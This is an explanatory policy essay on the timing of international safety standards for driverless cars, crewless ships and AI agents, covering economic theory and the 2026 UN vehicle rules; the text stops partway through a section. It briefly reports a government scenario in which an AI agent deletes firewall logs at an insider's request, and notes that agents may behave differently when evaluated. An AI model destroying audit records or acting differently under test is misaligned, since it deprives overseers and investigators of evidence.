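# When countries should cooperate on safety standards for autonomous systems

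## What the dispute over timing is about

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, crewless ships and AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a code environment or another program. Firms sell these systems in many countries, and some systems cross borders themselves, so there is a clear case for common safety standards. People who work on the subject disagree about when to seek them. Some think countries should cooperate early and share what practitioners have learned, before national rules diverge. Others think firms and governments should apply basic safety practices now rather than wait for better techniques.

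### Three autonomous systems

Driverless taxis are already common in some places. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered rides in 14 cities in early September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). These cars use their sensors to build a model of the road, then plan a path and drive it. This can go wrong, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect her under the car and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (Bauranov, 2026, *A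 Crash Course for Robotaxis*).

Crewless cargo ships are at a much earlier stage. Few fully crewless or remotely operated commercial ships sail today, though trials are expanding, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with automated decision support to a ship whose systems determine its actions without human direction (Morgan, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, 2026). For remotely operated ships, much of the danger comes at the handover to a human operator. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026) describes failing links, worsening visibility, and an operator on shore who must take control after a long stretch of trouble-free automation.

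The third example is software with no physical body. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partners in four other countries, describes a scenario in which an agent installs software patches on a company's devices and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record that investigators would have needed.

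### Why learned behaviour is harder to vouch for

Engineers can argue that conventional equipment is safe because they know how it fails. Hardware obeys physical laws and conventional programs follow logical ones, and engineers have used these laws to build fault models, which are tested accounts of what can go wrong and therefore of what to control and check. They can't rely on either kind of law for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, since no programmer wrote the rule it uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow. Safety engineers and researchers who met in Germany in April 2024 concluded that no theory of how learned models operate is yet good enough for engineers to work out what to test from it, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. The group also said that relating safety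 requirements about pedestrians to the pixels a network processes remains an open challenge.

Counting accidents, the obvious alternative, is slow for rare harms. By February 2026, Bauranov writes, Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths, against a US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. With only two deaths, a standard 95 per cent statistical interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, so the death record is compatible with a car far safer than the average driver or one three times as deadly. Minor crashes are more frequent, so counting them gives an answer sooner. Even then, the calculation assumes that the software does not change, which Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt.

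Formal verification would avoid the wait by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, but *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that the method scales badly and that many of the properties that matter have no mathematical form. The engineers in Germany thought it unlikely that anyone would formally model whole neural networks, though they knew of successful work on the parts of a system that plan its path. AI agents pose a further difficulty because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, they may behave differently during an evaluation, which weakens the test as evidence.

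Advanced techniques are methods still under research that would give stronger assurance, such as proofs about a learned system's behaviour and reliable inspection of a model's inner workings. Basic safety practices are measures that people can apply with existing knowledge: hazard analysis, operating limits, restricted access, logging, a tested way to stop, and plans for incidents. Most come from older industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) traces safety engineering to fields such as aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control, where the aim is a system that does minimal harm even when some components fail.

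### What a standard is and how it travels

A safety standard is an agreed written requirement or method for making a system safe or showing that it is safe. It is voluntary unless a law adopts it. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, distinguishes product standards from process standards. A product standard describes the product, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, or a way of testing it. A process standard describes how an organisation works. For instance, ISO 26262 covers how a carmaker manages the risk of malfunctioning electronics over the life of a vehicle.

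Safety assurance for learned systems has to rely more on process standards, because nobody has yet written a product test that would settle whether such a system is safe. But a firm can follow every prescribed step and still build a dangerous machine, and Troubitsyna and colleagues warn of companies that treat compliance as a checklist.

The incentives to follow standards also differ. Every maker of Wi-Fi equipment gains by following the Wi-Fi standard, since a device that cannot connect to others is worthless. Safety is often more like pollution, where the firm pays for the precaution and much of the benefit goes to other people. Cihon models the Wi-Fi case as a coordination game and the pollution case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Standards for the pollution type of problem need a regulator, an auditor or a large customer to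 enforce them.

A practice usually begins inside firms, where engineers find that it works. Experts then propose it to a standards body. The main ones for autonomous systems are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. The engineers' association IEEE also writes standards. Their committees work by consensus, which does not require unanimity. A UN body can then use the text in international rules. The International Maritime Organization's treaty on the safety of life at sea refers to ISO product standards, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes common vehicle regulations. Countries then put the international rule into national law, though a legislature or regulator can also cite an ISO standard directly.

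Trade law encourages the process, since members of the World Trade Organization must use international standards under its agreement on technical barriers to trade. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* points out that the agreement covers only goods, while many AI standards will apply to services. The agreement therefore covers cars and ships, but probably not an AI agent that a customer rents over the internet.

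The dispute over timing arises because the sequence starts from operating experience. There is little such experience with autonomous systems, and the firms that run them hold most of it.

### The case for early cooperation

Cihon argues that competition between countries may become a race towards lax rules, because governments that want an AI industry offer incentives without adding oversight to match. Standards bodies already have procedures for settling technical disputes, so countries do not need to create an institution first. A modest agreement on definitions and measurements can also prepare the way for a stricter one, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol. Because standard-setting may grow more contentious with time, as it did in telecommunications, he wants engagement "sooner rather than later". He addressed his recommendations to AI laboratories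 and researchers, who hold much of the practical knowledge.

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, extended the argument to governments in 2021. It argued that AI policy was still new everywhere and less tied to existing legal traditions, so countries could align it more closely than older fields of law. If rules diverged, developers would have to build different versions of the same system for different markets, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. One of its proposals was for regulators to keep a shared collection of what they learn from supervised trials of new products. Brookings thought this was feasible in the short term because it needs no common rules.

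Bauranov gives the most concrete reason to share experience. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo car struck a metal barrier, tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles before stopping. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed still. He writes about American companies, but his reasoning applies at least as well to companies in different countries.

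There are precedents for settling rules first. In Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*, François Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party on automated vehicles, recalls that regulations for electric vehicles were ready before the cars reached the market. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, because engineers already knew how to test for most of the hazards of an electric car, but they lack that knowledge for learned behaviour.

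### The case for basic practices now

In the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom concede that the relevant standards are immature and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. They conclude that organisations should assume an agent may behave unexpectedly, and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In practice this means using agents only for low-risk tasks, never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

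The argument is strong because these measures do not depend on understanding the model. If the company had denied the patching agent write access to the firewall logs, the logs would have survived regardless of what happened inside the model or how cleverly the insider phrased the request. The agencies add that an AI system is still an IT system, so most of the necessary knowledge has existed for years.

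An agent confined to low-risk tasks does less useful work, and Troubitsyna and colleagues note that restricting a learned component with conventional safeguards sacrifices much of its ability to handle new situations. Operating limits also prevent only the harms that people anticipated when setting them. But an operator who has to decide this month often has no other realistic safeguard.

### Where the two cases collide

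The case for early cooperation concerns when countries should agree and with whom, while the case for basic practices concerns what operators should do in the meantime. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three models of cooperation, each with a different set of countries. A government can accept both cases, as officials from five countries did when they agreed on the agencies' guidance that organisations should act before standards mature. In practice, however, early cooperation and basic practices still interfere with each other.

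National supervision and international committees draw on the same few experts. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith told the US Senate in February 2026 that the federal agencies for road and truck safety are "tiny", that their mandates are already impossible, and that supervising automated vehicles will take specialists they do not have. According to Bauranov, the road agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that he is the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. He also helped to organise the 2024 meeting in Germany, which suggests that the supply of experts may be thin. One busy professor does not prove a shortage, but inspectors who serve on international committees have less time to inspect.

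Local practices can also become incompatible rules. Existing vehicle standards give no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment, so companies wrote their own protocols, which Troubitsyna and colleagues found had become inconsistent. Legislatures do the same on a larger scale. *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* (Madden, 2026) reports that roughly half of US states had their own rules for driverless cars by February 2026. Each state may have acted sensibly, but a carmaker still has to satisfy all of them. The risk of incompatibility is greater for detailed vehicle requirements than for a practice like keeping logs, which a firm can usually adapt to another country's format.

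A firm or government that dislikes a precaution can also delay it by saying that it is waiting for the international text. This excuse works only while everyone treats adopting the precaution and reaching an international agreement as one decision. To address the risk of delay, Brookings proposes that governments agree on consequences for anyone who uses standards bodies to "slow down or stall" the work. Koopman, in *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, goes further and accuses automated-vehicle companies of trying to avoid both regulation and their own industry's safety standards. Slow talks alone would not establish that motive.

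### Exchange, text and law

Much of the disagreement over timing goes away when exchanging experience, agreeing on a written standard, and making that standard binding are considered separately. Countries can start exchanging experience immediately. They need a shared vocabulary for incidents and some protection for those who report them, and participants can correct a mistaken report soon afterward.

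A numerical safety threshold for self-driving cars fixed in 2019 would have been a guess. That year, as the World Economic Forum was about to convene some 40 experts to begin work on global guidelines, Axios' *The race to write global rules for self-driving cars* (2019) reported that the methods for judging the cars' safety were still in development. Five years later, Troubitsyna and colleagues still found no broadly accepted numerical measure of whether such a car is safe enough. Countries can adopt a goal-based rule earlier, because it states the safety result, leaves the method open, and so specifies less that could turn out to be wrong, although inspectors then have to judge each method on its merits.

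Binding law carries penalties and is the hardest of the three to reverse, which is a reason to wait. But while a safety standard is voluntary, firms that ignore it save money. A country can shorten the voluntary period by making basic practices compulsory at home while the international text is still being drafted.

Whether standards should come before or after practical experience is also unsettled. Brookings is interested in early cooperation but wants international standard-setting to wait until the technology has reached a certain maturity and there are use cases to learn from. The IMO's members started with a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July 2026. A formal phase of gathering experience under the code is to follow, and binding rules are planned for 2032.

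## What agreeing early and agreeing late each cost

The IMO's plan leaves about six years between a voluntary code and binding rules. Whether that is prudent or too slow depends on what countries lose by committing too soon and what they lose by waiting. Economists and writers on technology policy studied this question long before driverless taxis existed. They wrote about cars, product standards and wilderness, so some of their assumptions apply to safety rules better than others.

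### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Many writers cite that passage, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that few of them engage with the rest of his argument.

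Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge blamed entrenchment, in which other technologies come to depend on an established one, so changing it means changing them too.

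Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that this argument assumes that technologies have an early stage and a late one, that the knowledge that counts is the ability to predict consequences, and that control comes from outside, for example from politicians. Autonomous systems fit these assumptions loosely. "Early" means something different for driverless taxis than for crewless ships. The firms that run these systems can also use a software update to change how the systems behave long after the public has come to depend on them, whereas a carmaker in 1908 could not have altered every engine on the road overnight.

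The assumption about knowledge has the weakest historical support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators can know what a new engine's exhaust will do to people downwind without understanding the engine, because the chemistry has not changed. According to the article, most of the period's major successes involved familiar harms like this.

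Part of the risk from a driverless car is familiar in the same sense. A heavy object that hits someone at speed injures them whatever software is driving, so regulators can write a rule that keeps speeds low near pedestrians, or keeps a car still after a collision, without a theory of neural networks. But engineers can't yet predict when the software will fail to notice a pedestrian. AI agents are a worse case. The article's list of risks that societies have found hard to manage includes those that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. An agent that can operate any program its user connects to it poses both kinds of risk.

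The article also covers nuclear power and aviation, where rare, severe failures were well controlled even though analysts could not reliably calculate their probability. A fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems, engineers built in several layers of protection, and lessons from minor failures spread through the industry. A few robotaxi companies with large fleets somewhat resemble airlines in this respect, but thousands of businesses renting AI agents do not.

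Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling report some of his suggestions for achieving this, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. He admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive.

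Croy objects that nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have worked out whether a more easily corrected kind of car was worth the extra money. If ignorance is total, he argues, there is no better reason to choose the flexible option than to choose at random. If it is only partial, people can make some predictions, and the dilemma is less severe. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Croy would therefore include some easily corrected options among the technologies under development, but would not require every technology to be easily corrected.

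His objection is strong against advice about whole technologies but weaker against advice about written rules. Negotiators who cannot predict what harm driverless cars will do in ten years can still estimate how hard it would be to amend an agreement, because they know how many governments must consent, how many legislatures must then act, and how long the last amendment took.

### Why a poor standard can outlast a better one

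Lock-in occurs when an early choice stays in force because changing it has become too burdensome. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) explain how this can happen even when a better standard is available. They consider goods that are worth more to each user when other people use compatible ones. If many people already use the old standard and can only switch gradually, the first to switch lose compatibility with the majority until others follow. These early switchers bear a disproportionate share of the burden of the transition, so each user would rather switch later. The result can be what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia, in which users keep the old standard even though switching would leave them better off as a group.

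They also describe the opposite failure, which they call excess momentum. Once a new standard catches on, the people still using the old one are stranded. Those who switch ignore that loss, so a switch can happen when it should not.

Safety rules share only part of this structure. A car that reliably detects pedestrians protects people in Norway whichever test Japan uses. Norway gains from using the same test because manufacturers then bring evidence its inspectors already know how to read. The incentive to adopt a common test therefore comes mainly from trade, and it gets stronger with every country that joins.

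Unlike ordinary users of a standard, a government can also order all the firms in its territory to change on the same day, but nobody can give that order to forty governments at once. Lock-in within one country is therefore largely a political problem, while lock-in between countries is closer to the problem Farrell and Saloner describe, with each government waiting to see whether the others will move. Remote updates help a little, since a firm may be able to update cars already on the road to meet a new rule, but they don't retrain inspectors who learned the old method or rebuild test tracks designed for it.

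### What waiting is worth

A choice that is hard to reverse can be worth delaying. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this precise for a tract of wild land. The owner can develop it now or later, but development is permanent, and nobody knows yet how much people will value the land if it stays wild. An owner who expects to learn more before the next decision should put an extra value on leaving the land alone.

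An example with invented numbers shows where the extra value comes from. Suppose that developing a piece of land yields 4 in each of two periods, while leaving it wild yields 2 in the first period and then, with equal chances, either 9 or nothing in the second. An owner who had to decide for both periods today would compare 4 + 4 = 8 with 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 and develop the land. But an owner who will learn the wild land's second-period value before that period begins can wait, then keep the land wild if it is worth 9 and develop it if it is worth nothing. Waiting then yields 2 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 8.5 on average, which is more than developing at once. Economists call the 2 that learning adds to the value of waiting the quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the owner in the example cares only about averages.

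According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) account of the method, the value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. Uncertainty is plentiful with autonomous systems, but the other two conditions need a closer look.

In the land example, the information arrives without any effort to collect it, but most information about autonomous systems comes from running them and recording what goes wrong. A government that postpones a rule can learn from the delay if it collects incident reports in the meantime. Otherwise, it will face much the same decision later, with more systems in use.

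Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and it applies to more than binding law. Investments can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets, and a laboratory that can run only one prescribed test is similar. Deaths are the least reversible outcome in this field, because a country can lift a restriction that proves needless but cannot reverse those caused by a system it allowed.

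Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to change later, rather than delay as such. That usually means waiting to adopt a binding international text, but for a domestic speed limit on driverless cars, or a ban on letting an agent delete logs, it more often means acting now and relaxing the rule if experience allows. Their result also concerns simple cases, such as an all-or-nothing choice, whereas countries can agree on one part of a subject and leave the rest open.

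### The case against delay

Separate national rules make firms prove the same thing several times. A company that sells one vehicle in ten countries may need ten approvals, and a substantial software change can reopen all of them. Brookings notes that a product may combine a language model built in Canada, a video algorithm trained in Japan and network analysis from France, and that the specialised firms that make such parts can thrive only if one version is acceptable in many places. It also warns that different rules on collecting and storing data make the data less useful to others.

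The last of these drawbacks may be the most serious for safety. Suppose one country requires a car to pull over after a collision and another requires it to stay where it is. A manufacturer can load different software in each country, but the miles driven in one are then weaker evidence about safety in the other. Measuring the rate of severe accidents already takes a great many miles of driving, and divergent rules split those miles into smaller pools.

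Countries can reduce these costs without adopting a common standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) lists the ways in which products come to work together: users converge on their own, a consensus body negotiates a standard, everyone follows a leader, or someone supplies a converter (or users simply support both systems). Mutual recognition is a kind of converter for regulators, since each country accepts products approved in the others without approving them again. A simpler one is a table showing which of one country's tests meet another's requirements. But a regulator will accept a foreign certificate only if it trusts the testing behind it, and that trust is hard to build between countries that have never compared their methods.

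Delay also gives people time to develop a stake in national rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it. Groups can form around a rule in much the same way. Firms that have paid to comply with it have an advantage over foreign rivals that have not, and officials who have built careers on administering it will be reluctant to start again. This fits Brookings's point that AI policy is easier to align while it is new.

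Waiting to agree also allows harm in the meantime. In environmental regulation, according to the same article, society usually lets a harmful activity spread first and cleans it up afterwards. The clean-up can work very well. Estimated deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The drop of about 10,000 deaths a year gives an idea of how many people died in each earlier year because those controls were not in place. The article counts this pattern as a success only where the damage is gradual and nature can recover from it.

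Waiting for evidence is also less neutral than it sounds. The article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads fisheries authorities to resolve uncertainty optimistically and allow too much fishing, even when the law requires them to prevent it. A regulator who promises to act on driverless cars once the data are clear may face the same pressure when interpreting the data.

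However, the coal figures come from controls on American power stations, which the United States could tighten by itself. The figures are a strong argument against delaying precautions but a much weaker one against delaying an international agreement. The case for early agreement has to rest mainly on the cost of countries adopting different standards, and nobody knows that cost well for autonomous systems.

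### The case against haste

An early agreement may lock in a poor method, since negotiators are still partly guessing which tests predict safe behaviour. A country that guesses wrong alone can correct itself, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake. When forty countries adopt the same poor method, the error is harder to correct, and harder to notice because none of them is using another method to compare it with.

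This is a reason to accept some variety at first. Croy argues that when knowledge is scarce, it is sensible to pursue diverse alternatives and narrow them as predictions improve. Brookings accepts a version of this, although it argues for cooperation. It does not want complete harmonisation, and it expects countries to agree on basic principles while competing over solutions that others can later adopt. But variety is only useful as an experiment if somebody compares the results. Countries that use different methods and never exchange data have all the disadvantages of divergence and learn little from it.

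Agreeing early can also favor whoever drafts first. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) contrasts two ways of arriving at a common standard. The parties can negotiate in a committee before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, or one party can make such a choice alone and the others follow. A large country can use the second route by publishing a detailed rule and leaving smaller countries to copy it, which takes less work than drafting their own. The large country's firms already comply with the rule, while the smaller countries adopt one that wasn't written for their roads or courts.

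Committees do not remove the advantage, because the text of a standard reflects the views of whoever takes part. In 2019, Cihon found that leading AI research organisations concerned about risk were conspicuously absent from standards work, which at ISO and IEEE dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethics. Meanwhile, China and the United States had declared priorities for international AI standards. Cihon wanted the research organisations to take part. Another possible conclusion is that a committee should not settle safety methods while the people who know most about them are absent. Some go further and would have standards bodies leave the newest issues to others.

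Cihon also suggests a way to avoid part of the problem. A group can develop a standard on its own and then transfer it to an international body under existing procedures. This gives engineers time to find out whether a method works before dozens of governments depend on it. The group that did the early work still has a head start, but it has results to offer as well as a draft.

### A worked example

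The numbers in the following example are invented and the units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between the results matters. A country can wait, adopt basic safety practices at home, or join an early international agreement.

- H is the harm that early common rules avoid, set at 10.
- Hu is the harm that the country avoids by acting at home, set at 8.
- d is the chance that national rules diverge, set at 0.6, and Cd is the cost of reconciling them afterwards, set at 30.
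- q is the chance that a better technique arrives, set at 0.7, and Cr is the cost of revising an agreed rule to make use of it, set at 60.

Waiting avoids no harm and risks divergence, so its expected result is −d × Cd = −0.6 × 30 = −18. Home practices carry the same risk but avoid some harm, which gives Hu − d × Cd = 8 − 18 = −10. Early agreement removes the risk of divergence but adds the risk of revision, which gives H − q × Cr = 10 − 42 = −32. On these numbers, the country should adopt home practices, and early agreement is the worst of the three choices.

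The ranking changes when the numbers do:

| Case | Wait | Home practices | Early agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −18 | −10 | −32 |
| Agreement easy to revise (Cr = 20) | −18 | −10 | −4 |
| Divergence unlikely (d = 0.2) | −6 | +2 | −32 |
| Both changes | −6 | +2 | −4 |

Early agreement is better than home practices when q × Cr is smaller than d × Cd + (H − Hu), meaning that the expected cost of revision is smaller than the expected cost of divergence plus whatever extra harm the common rules avoid. With the starting values, the right-hand side is 18 + 2 = 20, so early agreement is better only if revising it costs less than about 28.6. If revision costs 60, early agreement is worse even when divergence is certain, because the expected cost of revision is 42 and the right-hand side is only 32. In this example, a country that wants early agreement should put much of its effort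 into making the text easy to amend, for instance by starting with a provisional code.

### What the example leaves out

Home practices beat waiting by exactly 8 in every row, but that margin is built into the example, which doesn't count the useful work the practices rule out. If that work were worth more than 8, waiting would be better.

The example also holds d fixed, although home practices can make divergence more likely once they become detailed national law. If they raised d from 0.6 to 0.9, their result would fall to 8 − 27 = −19, slightly worse than waiting. The two options break even if d rises by about 0.27.

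Early agreement looks better in the table than it would in practice, because the example assumes that its benefits begin at once. If talks take up half the period and everyone puts off safety measures until the talks end, the agreement avoids only 5 units of harm. Even the version that is easy to revise then yields 5 − 14 = −9, hardly better than acting at home. A country that applies basic practices during the talks avoids 4 units of harm in the first half and 5 in the second, so its result is 9 − 14 = −5, nearly as good as an agreement reached on the first day. The table omits this combination, but it is open to any country with enough experts to negotiate and apply basic practices at the same time.

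The chance of a better technique may also depend on the agreement. An agreed test gives researchers a reason to improve performance on it and less reason to look for a different test. Cihon hopes for the reverse, that good standards would draw funding away from opaque and unsafe methods. Either effect would change q, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

Perhaps the most important omission is that countries can choose not to revise the agreement. If a new technique is worth 15 and rewriting the agreement costs 60, they will keep the old method and forgo the 15. This loss is lock-in, but it is much smaller than 60. Early agreement then yields 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −0.5, which is better than −10 for home practices, even though the agreement is no easier to revise. Home practices are better only if the new technique is worth more than about 28.6, nearly three times the harm that the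 common rules avoid. A reliable way of inspecting what a model has learned might be worth that much, but a somewhat better braking test would not. The same reasoning limits the cost of divergence, since countries can keep their different rules if that costs less than reconciling them. If keeping them cost 10 instead of 30, home practices would yield 8 − 6 = +2 and would again be the better choice.

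## How driverless road vehicles got a common international rule

In June 2026, delegates from all the major car markets voted for common safety requirements for driverless vehicles. Preparatory work had begun about ten years earlier, when very few such vehicles carried passengers, and by the time of the vote thousands did. Those ten years give some evidence of how early countries can agree, and what they can agree on before anyone knows how to measure whether a driverless car is safe enough.

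### Who proposes, who drafts and who votes

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is UNECE's forum for vehicle rules. It dates from 1952, and any UN member can take part, not only European ones. It meets in March, June and November, and specialised working parties discuss the proposals at a technical level before each meeting, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). One of these, the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), has handled automated driving since June 2018.

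GRVA's members are mostly officials from transport ministries and vehicle approval authorities. Industry associations, research organisations and campaign groups also attend and submit papers, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley. Informal working groups under GRVA do most of the drafting.

Proposals can come from outside government. In May 2026 the non-profit Sentient Futures asked GRVA to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and GRVA passed the question to a drafting session in July. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, includes the exchange in the session reports that accompany its *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

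Each of the two treaties has its own committee, in which only the parties to that treaty vote. Industry still has considerable influence on the text before the vote. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, says in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that its experts helped engineer the new rules. Their involvement gives officials knowledge they would otherwise lack, but it also lets firms help write the rules they must follow.

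### Two treaties for two ways of checking cars

In the EU and Japan, an authority tests and approves a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards.

The 1958 agreement suits the first group. It has 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they adopt UN Regulations by qualified majority. Countries that apply a regulation recognize one another's approvals under it. A government can opt out of a regulation by giving notice that it disagrees.

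The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement instead, and the EU belongs to both. Members adopt Global Technical Regulations by consensus, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes these regulations as non-binding templates. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member should then start its own process to put the text into national law. A member that concludes it cannot do so must give WP.29 the reason in writing. Members can also keep stricter national rules, and none has to accept another's approvals.

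A single objection can block a text under the 1998 agreement, and voting for one commits a country to very little. Under the 1958 agreement, a government can be outvoted, but the regulation is binding on every country that applies it.

### Starting with a single lane

WP.29 first wrote a binding rule for a much narrower kind of automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed within its lane while the driver attends to something else. The driver must take over when the system signals. This is Level 3 automation. A Level 4 vehicle can drive without a driver standing by, at least in limited areas.

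The original regulation allowed the system to work only at speeds up to 60 km/h and on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In June 2022 WP.29 voted to raise the limit to 130 km/h and to permit automatic lane changes.

According to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020), the regulation is dated 24 June 2020, the parties received notice of it on 22 July, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. A notice of amendments followed on 25 July 2022, and the higher limit took effect in January 2023. The record now lists 57 parties that apply the regulation and eleven notices of amendments between October 2021 and January 2026. Some of those notices may concern the same change at different stages, but the regulation is clearly revised routinely.

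In the worked example earlier, early agreement made most sense when countries could revise it easily. WP.29's procedure makes the diplomatic part of revision easier because silence counts as consent, so nobody has to persuade dozens of legislatures to ratify each change. Manufacturers and inspectors still have to adapt to each one.

Starting at low speed also looks like the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended. But the higher speed limit cannot have been based on much experience, because WP.29 voted for it only 17 months after the regulation took effect. SpaceDaily's *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) reports that two years after that vote, GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, still described Level 3 cars as rare.

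### From first programme to final vote

The broader rules took longer. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a timeline from a company that sells vehicle security products, dates WP.29's programme on automated driving to 2015. A framework document followed in 2019. One group then defined what a system must do while another worked out how to check it, and the two efforts later merged. Canada's delegate said the work took a decade, while NHTSA counted only the last five years, when GRVA worked on the draft itself.

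GRVA approved drafts in January 2026 with some passages still undecided. NHTSA invited public comments on the drafts for 30 days, and experts met in Shanghai in February to discuss unresolved questions about data storage, audits and the documents manufacturers must supply. Data storage seems to have remained unresolved the longest. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* names it as the part GRVA still had to finish before June.

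The votes took place on 24 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted for the same rules under the 1998 agreement. The votes produced UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have the same technical requirements. Regulation 185 also contains the procedure authorities use to grant approvals.

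The rules cover passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles if they can perform the entire driving task under stated conditions, which means Level 3 automation and above. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance.

WP.29 also had to adapt older regulations written for vehicles with a driver. By June its expert groups had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The parties to the 1958 agreement adopted them alongside the new rules. The amendments let the older requirements apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The expert groups did not decide whether urban shuttles and delivery robots need their own category.

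### When the rules take effect

The rules' starting date depends on the treaty, and published reports disagree about it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected date as about a month after the vote, while Guichard told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027.

Under the 1998 agreement, the vote on 24 June 2026 was enough to establish Global Technical Regulation 26. The regulation imposes no requirements on manufacturers until a country puts it into national law.

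UN Regulation 185 takes longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement, giving them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. The one-month estimate fits neither treaty and may come from the roughly five weeks between the vote and the notice.

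### What a manufacturer has to show

A vehicle must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The rules set no numerical threshold for either requirement. The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself, such as area, road type, weather and light. Five duties provide the evidence that the vehicle meets the general requirements in those conditions.

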